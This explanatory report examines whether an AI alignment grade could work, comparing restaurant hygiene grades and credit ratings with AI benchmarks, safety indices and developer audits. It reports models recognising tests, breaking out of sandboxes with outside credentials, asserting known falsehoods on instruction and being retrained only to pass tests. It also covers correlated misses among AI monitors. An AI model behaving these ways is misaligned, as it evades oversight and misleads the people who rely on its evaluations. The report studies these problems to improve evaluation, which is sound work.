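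In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection results with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display them, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A restaurants and 0.7 percent at B restaurants, and fell by 1 percent at C restaurants.

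Restaurants' inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points when displaying grade cards became mandatory, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Some of this increase was probably due to lenient inspectors. The distribution of scores was smooth before the cards were introduced, but afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

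Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999 to check whether kitchens had really become cleaner. In 1998, admissions for food-borne digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. They also compared these admissions with those for digestive illnesses that cleaner restaurants should not affect, such as ulcers. They estimated that mandatory grade cards reduced food-borne admissions by 20 percent.

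Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited this result in 61 percent of the debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had also accepted the result while designing a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They began to doubt it when they found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied too much for their trial to detect even a 20 percent effect reliably.

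They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records revealed a huge salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, that had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Salmonella accounted for 61 percent of the food-borne admissions in the original study. The next table compares Los Angeles with neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

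| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of the cards, the rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and 41 percent in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, but the method still produced an estimated 24 percent benefit from mandatory cards, compared with 27 percent in Los Angeles.

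They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which allowed food-borne and other digestive illnesses to follow separate trends in Los Angeles but assumed a single trend for both in the comparison area. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions fell by about 17 percent and other digestive admissions rose by about 9 percent. Los Angeles saw almost identical changes. But when Southern California is the comparison area, the model averages its two trends, so Los Angeles appears to have done better than its neighbours on food-borne illness and worse on other digestive illness. Together, these two false differences create an apparent benefit of about 24 percent.

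With separate trends, the estimated effect of mandatory cards is zero, but the 95 percent interval runs from an 18 percent fall in admissions to a 22 percent rise, so a modest benefit remains possible. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of their working paper that the improved methods can't reliably detect even substantial effects.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not significant, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, since a restaurant chain, for example, might raise its standards across the whole region. The outbreak is still the better explanation. Salmonella rates were already falling before 1998, and it is hard to see why the cards would have helped Orange County more than Los Angeles.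 Ho and colleagues tested for regional spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The best evidence is therefore that the letter grades changed where people ate and the scores inspectors gave, but their effect on health is unknown.

### What people think a score means

Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, tested whether people understand hygiene scores. They asked 1,149 Californians online to guess how many of 100 San Francisco restaurants with a given score would have a high-risk health violation, such as one serious enough to make customers ill, and offered a bonus for accurate guesses. The table gives the average guesses of participants who received no extra help.

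| Inspection score | Restaurants with a high-risk violation | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% |

People got the order right but treated risk as if it rose gradually as scores fell. The most important difference on the scale is the drop from the 86–90 band to the 81–85 band, where the share of restaurants with a high-risk violation nearly triples. Someone who reads 84 as only slightly worse than 87 underestimates the difference in risk.

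Participants also underestimated how common good scores were. About 59 percent of restaurants scored above 90, but participants guessed 35 percent. They would therefore have thought a restaurant with a score of 88 was better than most, when it was in the lower half.

Extra information helped only a little. Kim and Martin showed a second group a table stating that 59 percent of restaurants scored above 90, but when asked for that share, the group still guessed 44 percent on average. A third group also received the health department's descriptions of what each score range meant. Its guesses of risk rose for every range, which made them more accurate for the worst restaurants but less accurate for the best ones.

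These beliefs could affect what people spend. On average, participants said they would pay $25.54 for a meal at their usual restaurant if it scored 96 to 100, and $13.22 if it scored 71 to 75. Kim and Martin estimate that the average would be $2.87 lower if people understood the scores correctly. These were survey answers, though, and most participants had not eaten in San Francisco in the previous six months.

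*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, suggests that presentation matters outside surveys as well. In the study, adding hygiene scores to restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for low scorers, relative to restaurants with higher scores. Yelp then added a written alert for low scorers, and intentions fell by another 9 percent. The alert added little information to the score, but customers no longer had to know which scores were bad. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

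Neither study tested showing an uncertainty range, such as "84 to 92" instead of 88. A range would show customers that a restaurant that scores 89 may be no dirtier than one that scores 90. But if customers read the range the way Kim and Martin's third group read the added descriptions, it could make them more worried about every restaurant without helping them choose between two.

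## What single grades do AI systems and developers already receive?

Chatbots and the companies that build them already get grades much like those in restaurant windows. Some are for a product's answers, and others are for a company's conduct or written promises. Developers also publish measures of their own models. None of these covers alignment as a whole, though the developers' measures come closest.

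### AILuminate's grades for chatbots

MLCommons, a non-profit with companies and academics on its board, runs a benchmark called AILuminate that grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent. The official test has 12,000 secret prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a group of AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that break them.

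| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

Only the top grade has a fixed standard. MLCommons bases the others on a reference score. It finds the two best-scoring small models that are openly available (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their two scores. These two models therefore always get at least a Good, however many harmful answers they give.

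Suppose the two best small models have violation rates of 0.6 and 1.0 percent, so the reference is 1.0 percent. A chatbot with a rate of 1.2 percent gets a Good. Another company then releases a small model with a rate of 0.5 percent. The best two are now at 0.5 and 0.6 percent, so the reference falls to 0.6 percent. The chatbot's rate is now twice the reference, so its grade drops to Fair, although its answers haven't changed.

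Unlike NHTSA's fixed baseline for cars, this baseline is designed to move so that expectations rise as the technology improves. If the baseline ever fell to 0.2 percent, no system could get a Very Good, because the required rate of 0.1 percent or less would already earn an Excellent.

The AI judges wrongly flag safe responses as violations much more often than they miss real violations. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has little effect on grades because the reference has the same bias. But adding the same error to both rates brings their ratio closer to 1. If a system's true rate is 0.6 percent and the reference's is 0.2 percent, the system should get a Poor. If the judges also wrongly flag 0.4 percent of each one's safe responses, the measured rates are about 1.0 and 0.6 percent, and the system gets a Fair. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that a system's margin of error can cover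 several grades.

MLCommons keeps the judges' details secret so that developers can't copy them into a filter that blocks exactly the responses the benchmark would flag. It also forbids developers from training a system to selectively refuse the tested topics. Developers who break the rules can face a permanent ban.

MLCommons' safety benchmark, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, is still at version 1.0 and lists English results for 15 systems. None got an Excellent, four got a Very Good, eight a Good, two a Fair and one a Poor. Google's small Gemma 2 9b got a higher grade (Very Good) than OpenAI's much better-known GPT-4o (Good). All 15 systems date from 2024, so these results are little help to anyone choosing between today's leading models.

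The software around a model can change its grade. Mistral Large got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter that moderates its output.

AILuminate measures only a small part of alignment. Developers usually intend their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a violation is often behavior the developer didn't intend. But a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score and be useless. The test also consists of single questions and answers, so it can't show whether a system would exceed its instructions during a long task.

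The questions imitate users with limited technical knowledge. An expert who adapted the attack to a particular model would get many more harmful answers. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval raised its prompts' success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. MLCommons now has a draft benchmark (version 0.5) for such attacks, but its report doesn't name the systems tested.

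### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies instead of products. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the areas and the grades for Anthropic, which ranked first.

| Area | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
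| Risk assessment | 6 | Testing for dangerous capabilities, by the company and outsiders | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Preparation for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | 3.0 |
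| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about products and risks, and positions on regulation | B+ | 3.3 |

Averaging these points gives 2.55. The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averages the exact score for each area, not the letter grades, which are rounded down. Either way, the overall grade is a C+, the same as a company would get with a C+ in every area.

That average doesn't show Anthropic's D+ in existential safety, the area most relevant to alignment. Its other five grades average 2.8, a B-. If existential safety counted for half the total, the average would be 2.05, a C. If the worst area set the grade, as it does for American bridges, Anthropic would get a D+ overall. The institute weighted all six areas equally, so the four indicators for existential safety count for as much as the ten for information sharing.

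| Company | Overall grade | Score | Highest area grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

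Rounding down also affects the headlines. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- and Mistral would be the only company with an F. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its fall from a C+ in the previous edition could be a very small change. The institute had also added two indicators since that edition, on safety incidents and military use. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

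Seven experts in AI research and governance set the grades. The institute gave them public documents, benchmark results, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well, using absolute standards, and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave the company a C or that one gave it an A and another an F.

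The experts interpreted some evidence differently. When companies had published little about whistleblowing, some experts thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises companies that release open models. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers can adapt these models and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models let outsiders examine the technology and prevent a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone.

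This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. It doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a company can release open models and still protect whistleblowers. Mistral had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but had none when the institute graded it.

Critics can also question the graders. The institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios points out that several panel members share its concerns. Two of the information-sharing indicators also give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could oppose that call and still build well-aligned models. The institute acknowledges that its experts' backgrounds affect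 their judgement. Its chair, Max Tegmark, defends the index by saying it already influences discussions inside the companies. More than half of the companies answered the latest survey.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety work from good work that a company keeps private, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

The index measures alignment very indirectly. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark scores for models, and those cover much besides alignment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using it to judge how vendors are governed, not to rank their products. One reviewer argued that some of the worst harms so far came from models whose alignment was arguably working "too well", because they flattered users or obeyed malicious ones.

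### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and covers only what companies have promised. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether the company states how much risk it will accept and whether it has a senior risk officer. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for the highest possible standard.

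Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. Even the leaders could improve a lot by copying other companies, because a company with the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Small differences between the scores mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25 to 50 percent would add about 0.4 points to the total, and the researchers acknowledge that the line between those two levels isn't always sharp. Two or three such judgements could put Google DeepMind, with 20 percent, ahead of Meta, with 21. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

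Other graders rank Meta well below Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another project that scores developers, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only written commitments, and that Meta's were more explicit about how threats might develop. Other graders also counted research and reports on individual models.

A company may not keep the commitments it is scored on. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report. A company with careful private practices but a vague document would score too low. The scores are useful for finding missing commitments, but they don't measure how any model behaves.

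### Developers' measures of their own models

Developers have the best access to their models, and they publish many of their findings in system cards, the long reports that accompany new releases. Some of these findings come from automated audits, in which AI models test the new model in invented situations and a judge model scores the transcripts.

In its audit for evaluation awareness, Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Cheema explains that a judge gives each transcript its score, based partly on the model's internal activity. A 1 means there is no sign of evaluation awareness. A score from 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness has no connection to what the model does. At 6 or more, the judge connects the awareness to a specific choice.

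This is an ordinal scale, and the published percentage depends on the cut-off. A slightly stricter judge that scored some 6s as 5s would lower the percentage even if the model stayed the same. A different set of invented situations could also change it. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing models that the same judge has scored in the same situations.

Anthropic often summarises a model by comparing it with earlier ones. For example, it described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. This helps a customer who already knows the older model, but it doesn't show whether either model behaves well. A summary can also hide a conflict between users and the business that deploys a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it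 knew were false. The business giving those instructions might consider this obedience even though its customers would consider it lying.

### What a "low" risk rating means

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the reasoning behind the company's ratings and breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have unknown, severe misalignment throughout its behaviour. Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if one did.

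The structure resembles a reactor's event tree but uses words instead of probabilities, and it is equally vulnerable to common-cause failure. The "very unlikely" judgement is based on four kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Suppose a badly misaligned model would get past each of two checks 20 percent of the time. It would get past both 4 percent of the time if the checks were independent, but up to 20 percent of the time if it could fool both by recognising tests. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, which was unexpectedly common, among the limitations of its assessment.

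The rating also covers more than alignment, because it depends on how much harm a model could do and whether monitoring would stop it. Better monitoring could keep the rating low even if the next model were less aligned. The same model can also carry different risks in different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

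Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides its risk categories by "vibes". Mowshowitz still thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low. This is mild support from a frequent critic, but neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz has given a failure rate that later events could contradict.

### What a 3.1 percent rate can be compared with

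One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with deliberately weak barriers and measures how often it uses credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) also presents this as an improvement in controlled tests.

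The comparison with Mythos 5 is useful if both models faced the same scenarios, because a fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. We can learn almost nothing from the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If their true rates were exactly 3.1 and 3.3 percent, a tester would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

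The 3.1 percent figure does not predict the rate in ordinary use, where barriers are usually stronger, most tasks give the model less incentive to misbehave, and there are fewer signs of a test.

Readers also can't compare the sandbox test's rate directly with rates from other tests. Mythos 5's rate was 21 percent in the UK AISI exercise that Anthropic analysed, but that exercise used different tasks and a different definition of misbehaviour, so the figure doesn't mean the model behaved better there than in the sandbox test.

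The rate of misbehaviour can depend heavily on the unit counted. In one report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, meaning individual outputs. A long task can involve hundreds of completions. If each has an independent 0.01 percent chance of misbehaviour, a task with 200 completions has about a 2 percent chance of at least one unwanted action.

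Anthropic's search for real break-ins during cybersecurity tests shows the same problem. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and says it found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower even though the models hadn't become any safer, mostly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of tests and training.

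### The grades side by side

| Grade and grader | What it grades | Evidence | Scale | Does it measure alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, by MLCommons | Chat systems | Responses to 12,000 secret prompts | Poor to Excellent, mostly relative to small open models | Partly: refusal of harmful requests |
| AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute | Companies | Public records and a survey, judged by seven experts | F to A+ | Very indirectly |
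| Framework scores, by Stelling and colleagues | Written safety commitments | The frameworks' text | 0 to 100 percent | No |
| Automated audits, by developers | Models | Transcripts of invented situations, scored by a judge model | For Anthropic's awareness audit, 1 to 10, published as the share at 6 or more | Partly, depending on the trait |
| Risk rating, by Anthropic | A model and its safeguards | Tests, monitoring and a written argument | Words such as "low" | Partly: it also counts possible harm and safeguards |
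| Sandbox test, by Anthropic | Models | Scenarios with weak barriers | Percentage of scenarios | Yes, but only one kind of misbehaviour |

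## Which of these precedents carry over to AI alignment?

Grades in other fields were most informative when five conditions held: people agreed on the outcome to prevent, they had records of many failures, someone had tested whether the measurements predicted those failures, the product stayed the same after testing, and failures were roughly independent. No field met all five. For example, airlines have too few crashes to provide many failure records, and mortgage securities defaulted together. An alignment grade could meet some of these conditions for small, frequent failures but almost none for catastrophes.

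### Outcomes, records and changing products

People disagree about whose intentions define alignment, but testers can still count narrower failures, much as S&P counts defaults. Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents simulated customer service work with four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, check customers' identities, and resist attempts to get round company policy. But the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which may come from weak arithmetic rather than misalignment.

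Small failures like these are plentiful, but there are no records of the worst ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the catastrophes risk models try to anticipate have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Incident databases often record that something went wrong but not what the AI system contributed.

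The link between test results and real harm is also largely untested. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, not for estimating how likely or harmful its use would be. Even self-driving cars have this problem, although their crashes are easy to count. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that makers of robots and self-driving cars should prove that the failure rate is below a set threshold, but warns that simulations can understate the risk. Suppose a car's only weakness is that it crashes in one of every 100 encounters with a fallen ladder. If ladders appear on one in a million simulated trips but one in 100,000 real ones, the simulated crash rate is a tenth of the true rate. Alignment tests have the further problem that the model may recognise that it is in a simulation.

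A car model keeps the same frame after its crash test, but a developer can change an AI model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Borrowers change too, so rating agencies monitor them and revise their letter grades.

### Do AI systems fail independently?

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. If a certain wording makes a model ignore a spending limit, it can have that effect at every company that uses the model.

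Suppose three AI monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action one time in a million. If 10 percent of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects all three, they all miss about one action in 1,000. A shared cause can make two reactor pumps fail together in the same way. A company that assumed its monitors were independent would underestimate the rate of joint misses by a factor of about 1,000.

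Using models from different developers doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard (33 percent expected from random guessing) and 42 percent of the time on another (13 percent expected). More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

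Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this across 38 models and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess shared errors, but would not eliminate them.

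You can't work out how often all the models fail together from how often each pair does. Here are two invented groups of three models answering four questions.

| Question | Models in group A that get it wrong | Models in group B that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | None |

In both groups, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares exactly one error. But all three models in group A get question 1 wrong, while in group B at least one model gets each question right.

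Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this kind of gap among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a Gaussian copula fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent exceeds the prediction. Chen points out the parallel with CDOs, whose ratings relied on the same kind of formula.

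Taking a majority vote among models can give worse results than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

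Shared errors also affect grading, because developers use AI judges to score other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark answers without an answer key. All nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

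Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, and a model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may still notice sabotage. Some shared errors may also come from faulty questions, a possibility that *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises after finding that four models from two companies all failed on six of 46 science questions. That sample is too small to settle the matter. *Blind Spots* (2026), which examined command-line agents, comes closer to alignment. Disobeying the task's instructions was among the most frequent failures for every model it tested. None of these studies measures how often AI monitors miss the same dangerous action, so a developer who multiplies the monitors' miss rates together needs separate evidence that the misses are independent.

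### Should capability and alignment have separate grades?

A report on an AI system could have two separate entries, like a dam's hazard class and condition rating. One would describe the system's capabilities and access, which limit the harm it could do, and the other would give the evidence that it pursues its intended goals. Jackson and colleagues make a related distinction when they call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the harm also depends on who uses a system and how well potential targets are defended.

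Separate entries for capability and evidence of alignment would show what to do about a problem. If a highly capable model has weak evidence of alignment, its developer can restrict its access until there is better evidence. The capability entry could also change while the model stayed the same. Connecting an old model to a company's bank account increases the harm it could do, just as building houses below an old dam increases the harm its failure could cause.

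Engineers can map the land that a dam failure would flood, but the upper limit of an AI model's capability is harder to establish. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that capability tests establish only a lower limit. If testers fail to get a model to do something, a more skilled user may still succeed. A "low capability" entry could therefore understate the risk.

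The parallel also fails because a dam can't change the valley below it or behave differently during an inspection. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system may find and exploit ways to fail that its designers never considered. A capable model might get access that nobody gave it, which would increase the possible harm. It might also recognise that it is being tested, which would weaken the evidence of its alignment. The two entries are therefore linked, and the same test score deserves less confidence from a more capable model. A sensible rule would require stronger evidence as capability rises, just as high-hazard dams have to withstand larger floods.

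### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when engineers know a system's parts and how each can fail, but neural networks don't divide neatly into such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the method's structure but replace precise probabilities with broad bands.

1. Assessors go through a long list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the world and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold the others constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from doing a dangerous task well and from doing a useful task badly.
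2. They trace each harm step by step, forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.
3. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds down to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion.
4. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card then shows the highest level found in each area.

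For example, suppose an agent can make payments for a company. Assessors think there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will attempt an unauthorised transfer this year, a 1 in 20 chance that monitoring will miss the attempt, and a 1 in 5 chance that the company can't recover the money. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrecovered loss. If all three estimates are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 37 or as low as 1 in 27,000, which is a good reason to report a band rather than a single number.

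Showing the highest risk level prevents mild scenarios from hiding a severe one. But it gives a system with fifty scenarios at level 7 the same result as a system with one. The conversion table is also a risk matrix, with the weaknesses that Cox described. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single overall figure loses critical information, although their report card includes one alongside the details. In 2025 their tool was an early version in user testing, and they had not yet published full case studies.

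### Are the probabilities only expert judgement?

Reactor analysts can at least count pump failures, but critics object that AI experts often have to guess at every step, and that their guesses differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes prominent researchers disagreeing dramatically about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

Even a large panel's estimates are hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' assessments of 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm included, for example, over a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be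 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but the separate estimates don't show by how much.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends training experts to estimate probabilities, consulting varied panels, and running simulations that carry each expert's uncertainty through the calculation. These methods can reduce bias, but they can't supply the missing failure data.

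Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates are subjective and that another team might not reproduce them. They argue that rough bands with written assumptions are still a better basis for decisions than unexamined intuition, and that waiting for data could mean neglecting serious risks. Jackson and colleagues see the same dilemma, since the outcomes that could validate a risk model are the ones it is meant to prevent. They suggest partial checks, such as varying an uncertain input to see how much the result changes. They also argue that risk models that give different estimates of the total damage can still be useful if they rank safeguards in the same order.

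These replies justify using the estimates to choose safeguards. In the payment example, halving the monitor's miss rate halves the risk, whatever the other two probabilities are. But the replies don't justify publishing the total as a grade, because most readers would see it without the assumptions. Agreement between risk models is also weak evidence if they share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues raise a version of this worry about using language models as simulated experts to estimate the risks of language models.

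### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measure ordinary behaviour many times rather than guess about rare disasters. They tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with each agent attempting each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

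One measure scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. If *p* is its success rate, the score is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, while one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the formula measures only how repeatable its results are.

Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

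The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent with severe violations in 1 percent of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with minor violations in 4 percent. Rabanser and colleagues also report violations by severity, which a cautious buyer would need to see.

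They don't claim to measure alignment, and they warn that a reliable agent can still pursue the wrong goals. But the method would improve alignment tests. If a model takes a forbidden shortcut in one of every five runs, a tester who runs the task once has an 80 percent chance of missing it.

### Is an imperfect grade better than none?

Companies and governments already choose between AI systems, but without an alignment grade they rely on reputation, price and capability scores. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to improve alignment, which customers can't see. Even an uncalibrated grade could change that if it identified the worst models, as crash tests did with cars in Kahane's study.

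The case against a grade is that it could be most wrong about the most dangerous model, one capable enough to recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A grade also changes what developers and customers do. Suppose 10 of 100 models are badly misaligned, and a test fails 8 of them and passes the other 92 models. If developers withdraw the 8 that failed, only 2 of the remaining 92 are misaligned. But developers may instead retrain the 8 until they pass. If retraining fixes 4 of them and only teaches the other 4 to pass the test, 6 of the 100 models are still misaligned.

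If 10 percent of all models are dangerous but only 6 percent of those that pass a test are, choosing a model that passed reduces the risk. But if a passing grade persuades customers to give each model twice as much access, and harm rises in proportion, the expected harm is 20 percent higher than with no test. Something similar happened with AAA securities, for which banks had to hold less capital. An imperfect grade therefore does more good than harm only if it reduces the danger by more than it increases people's exposure to it. Using the grade to reject bad systems is safer than using it to relax oversight of good ones, although some sound models would be rejected because they behave worse in tests than in real use.

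### Design options for an alignment grade

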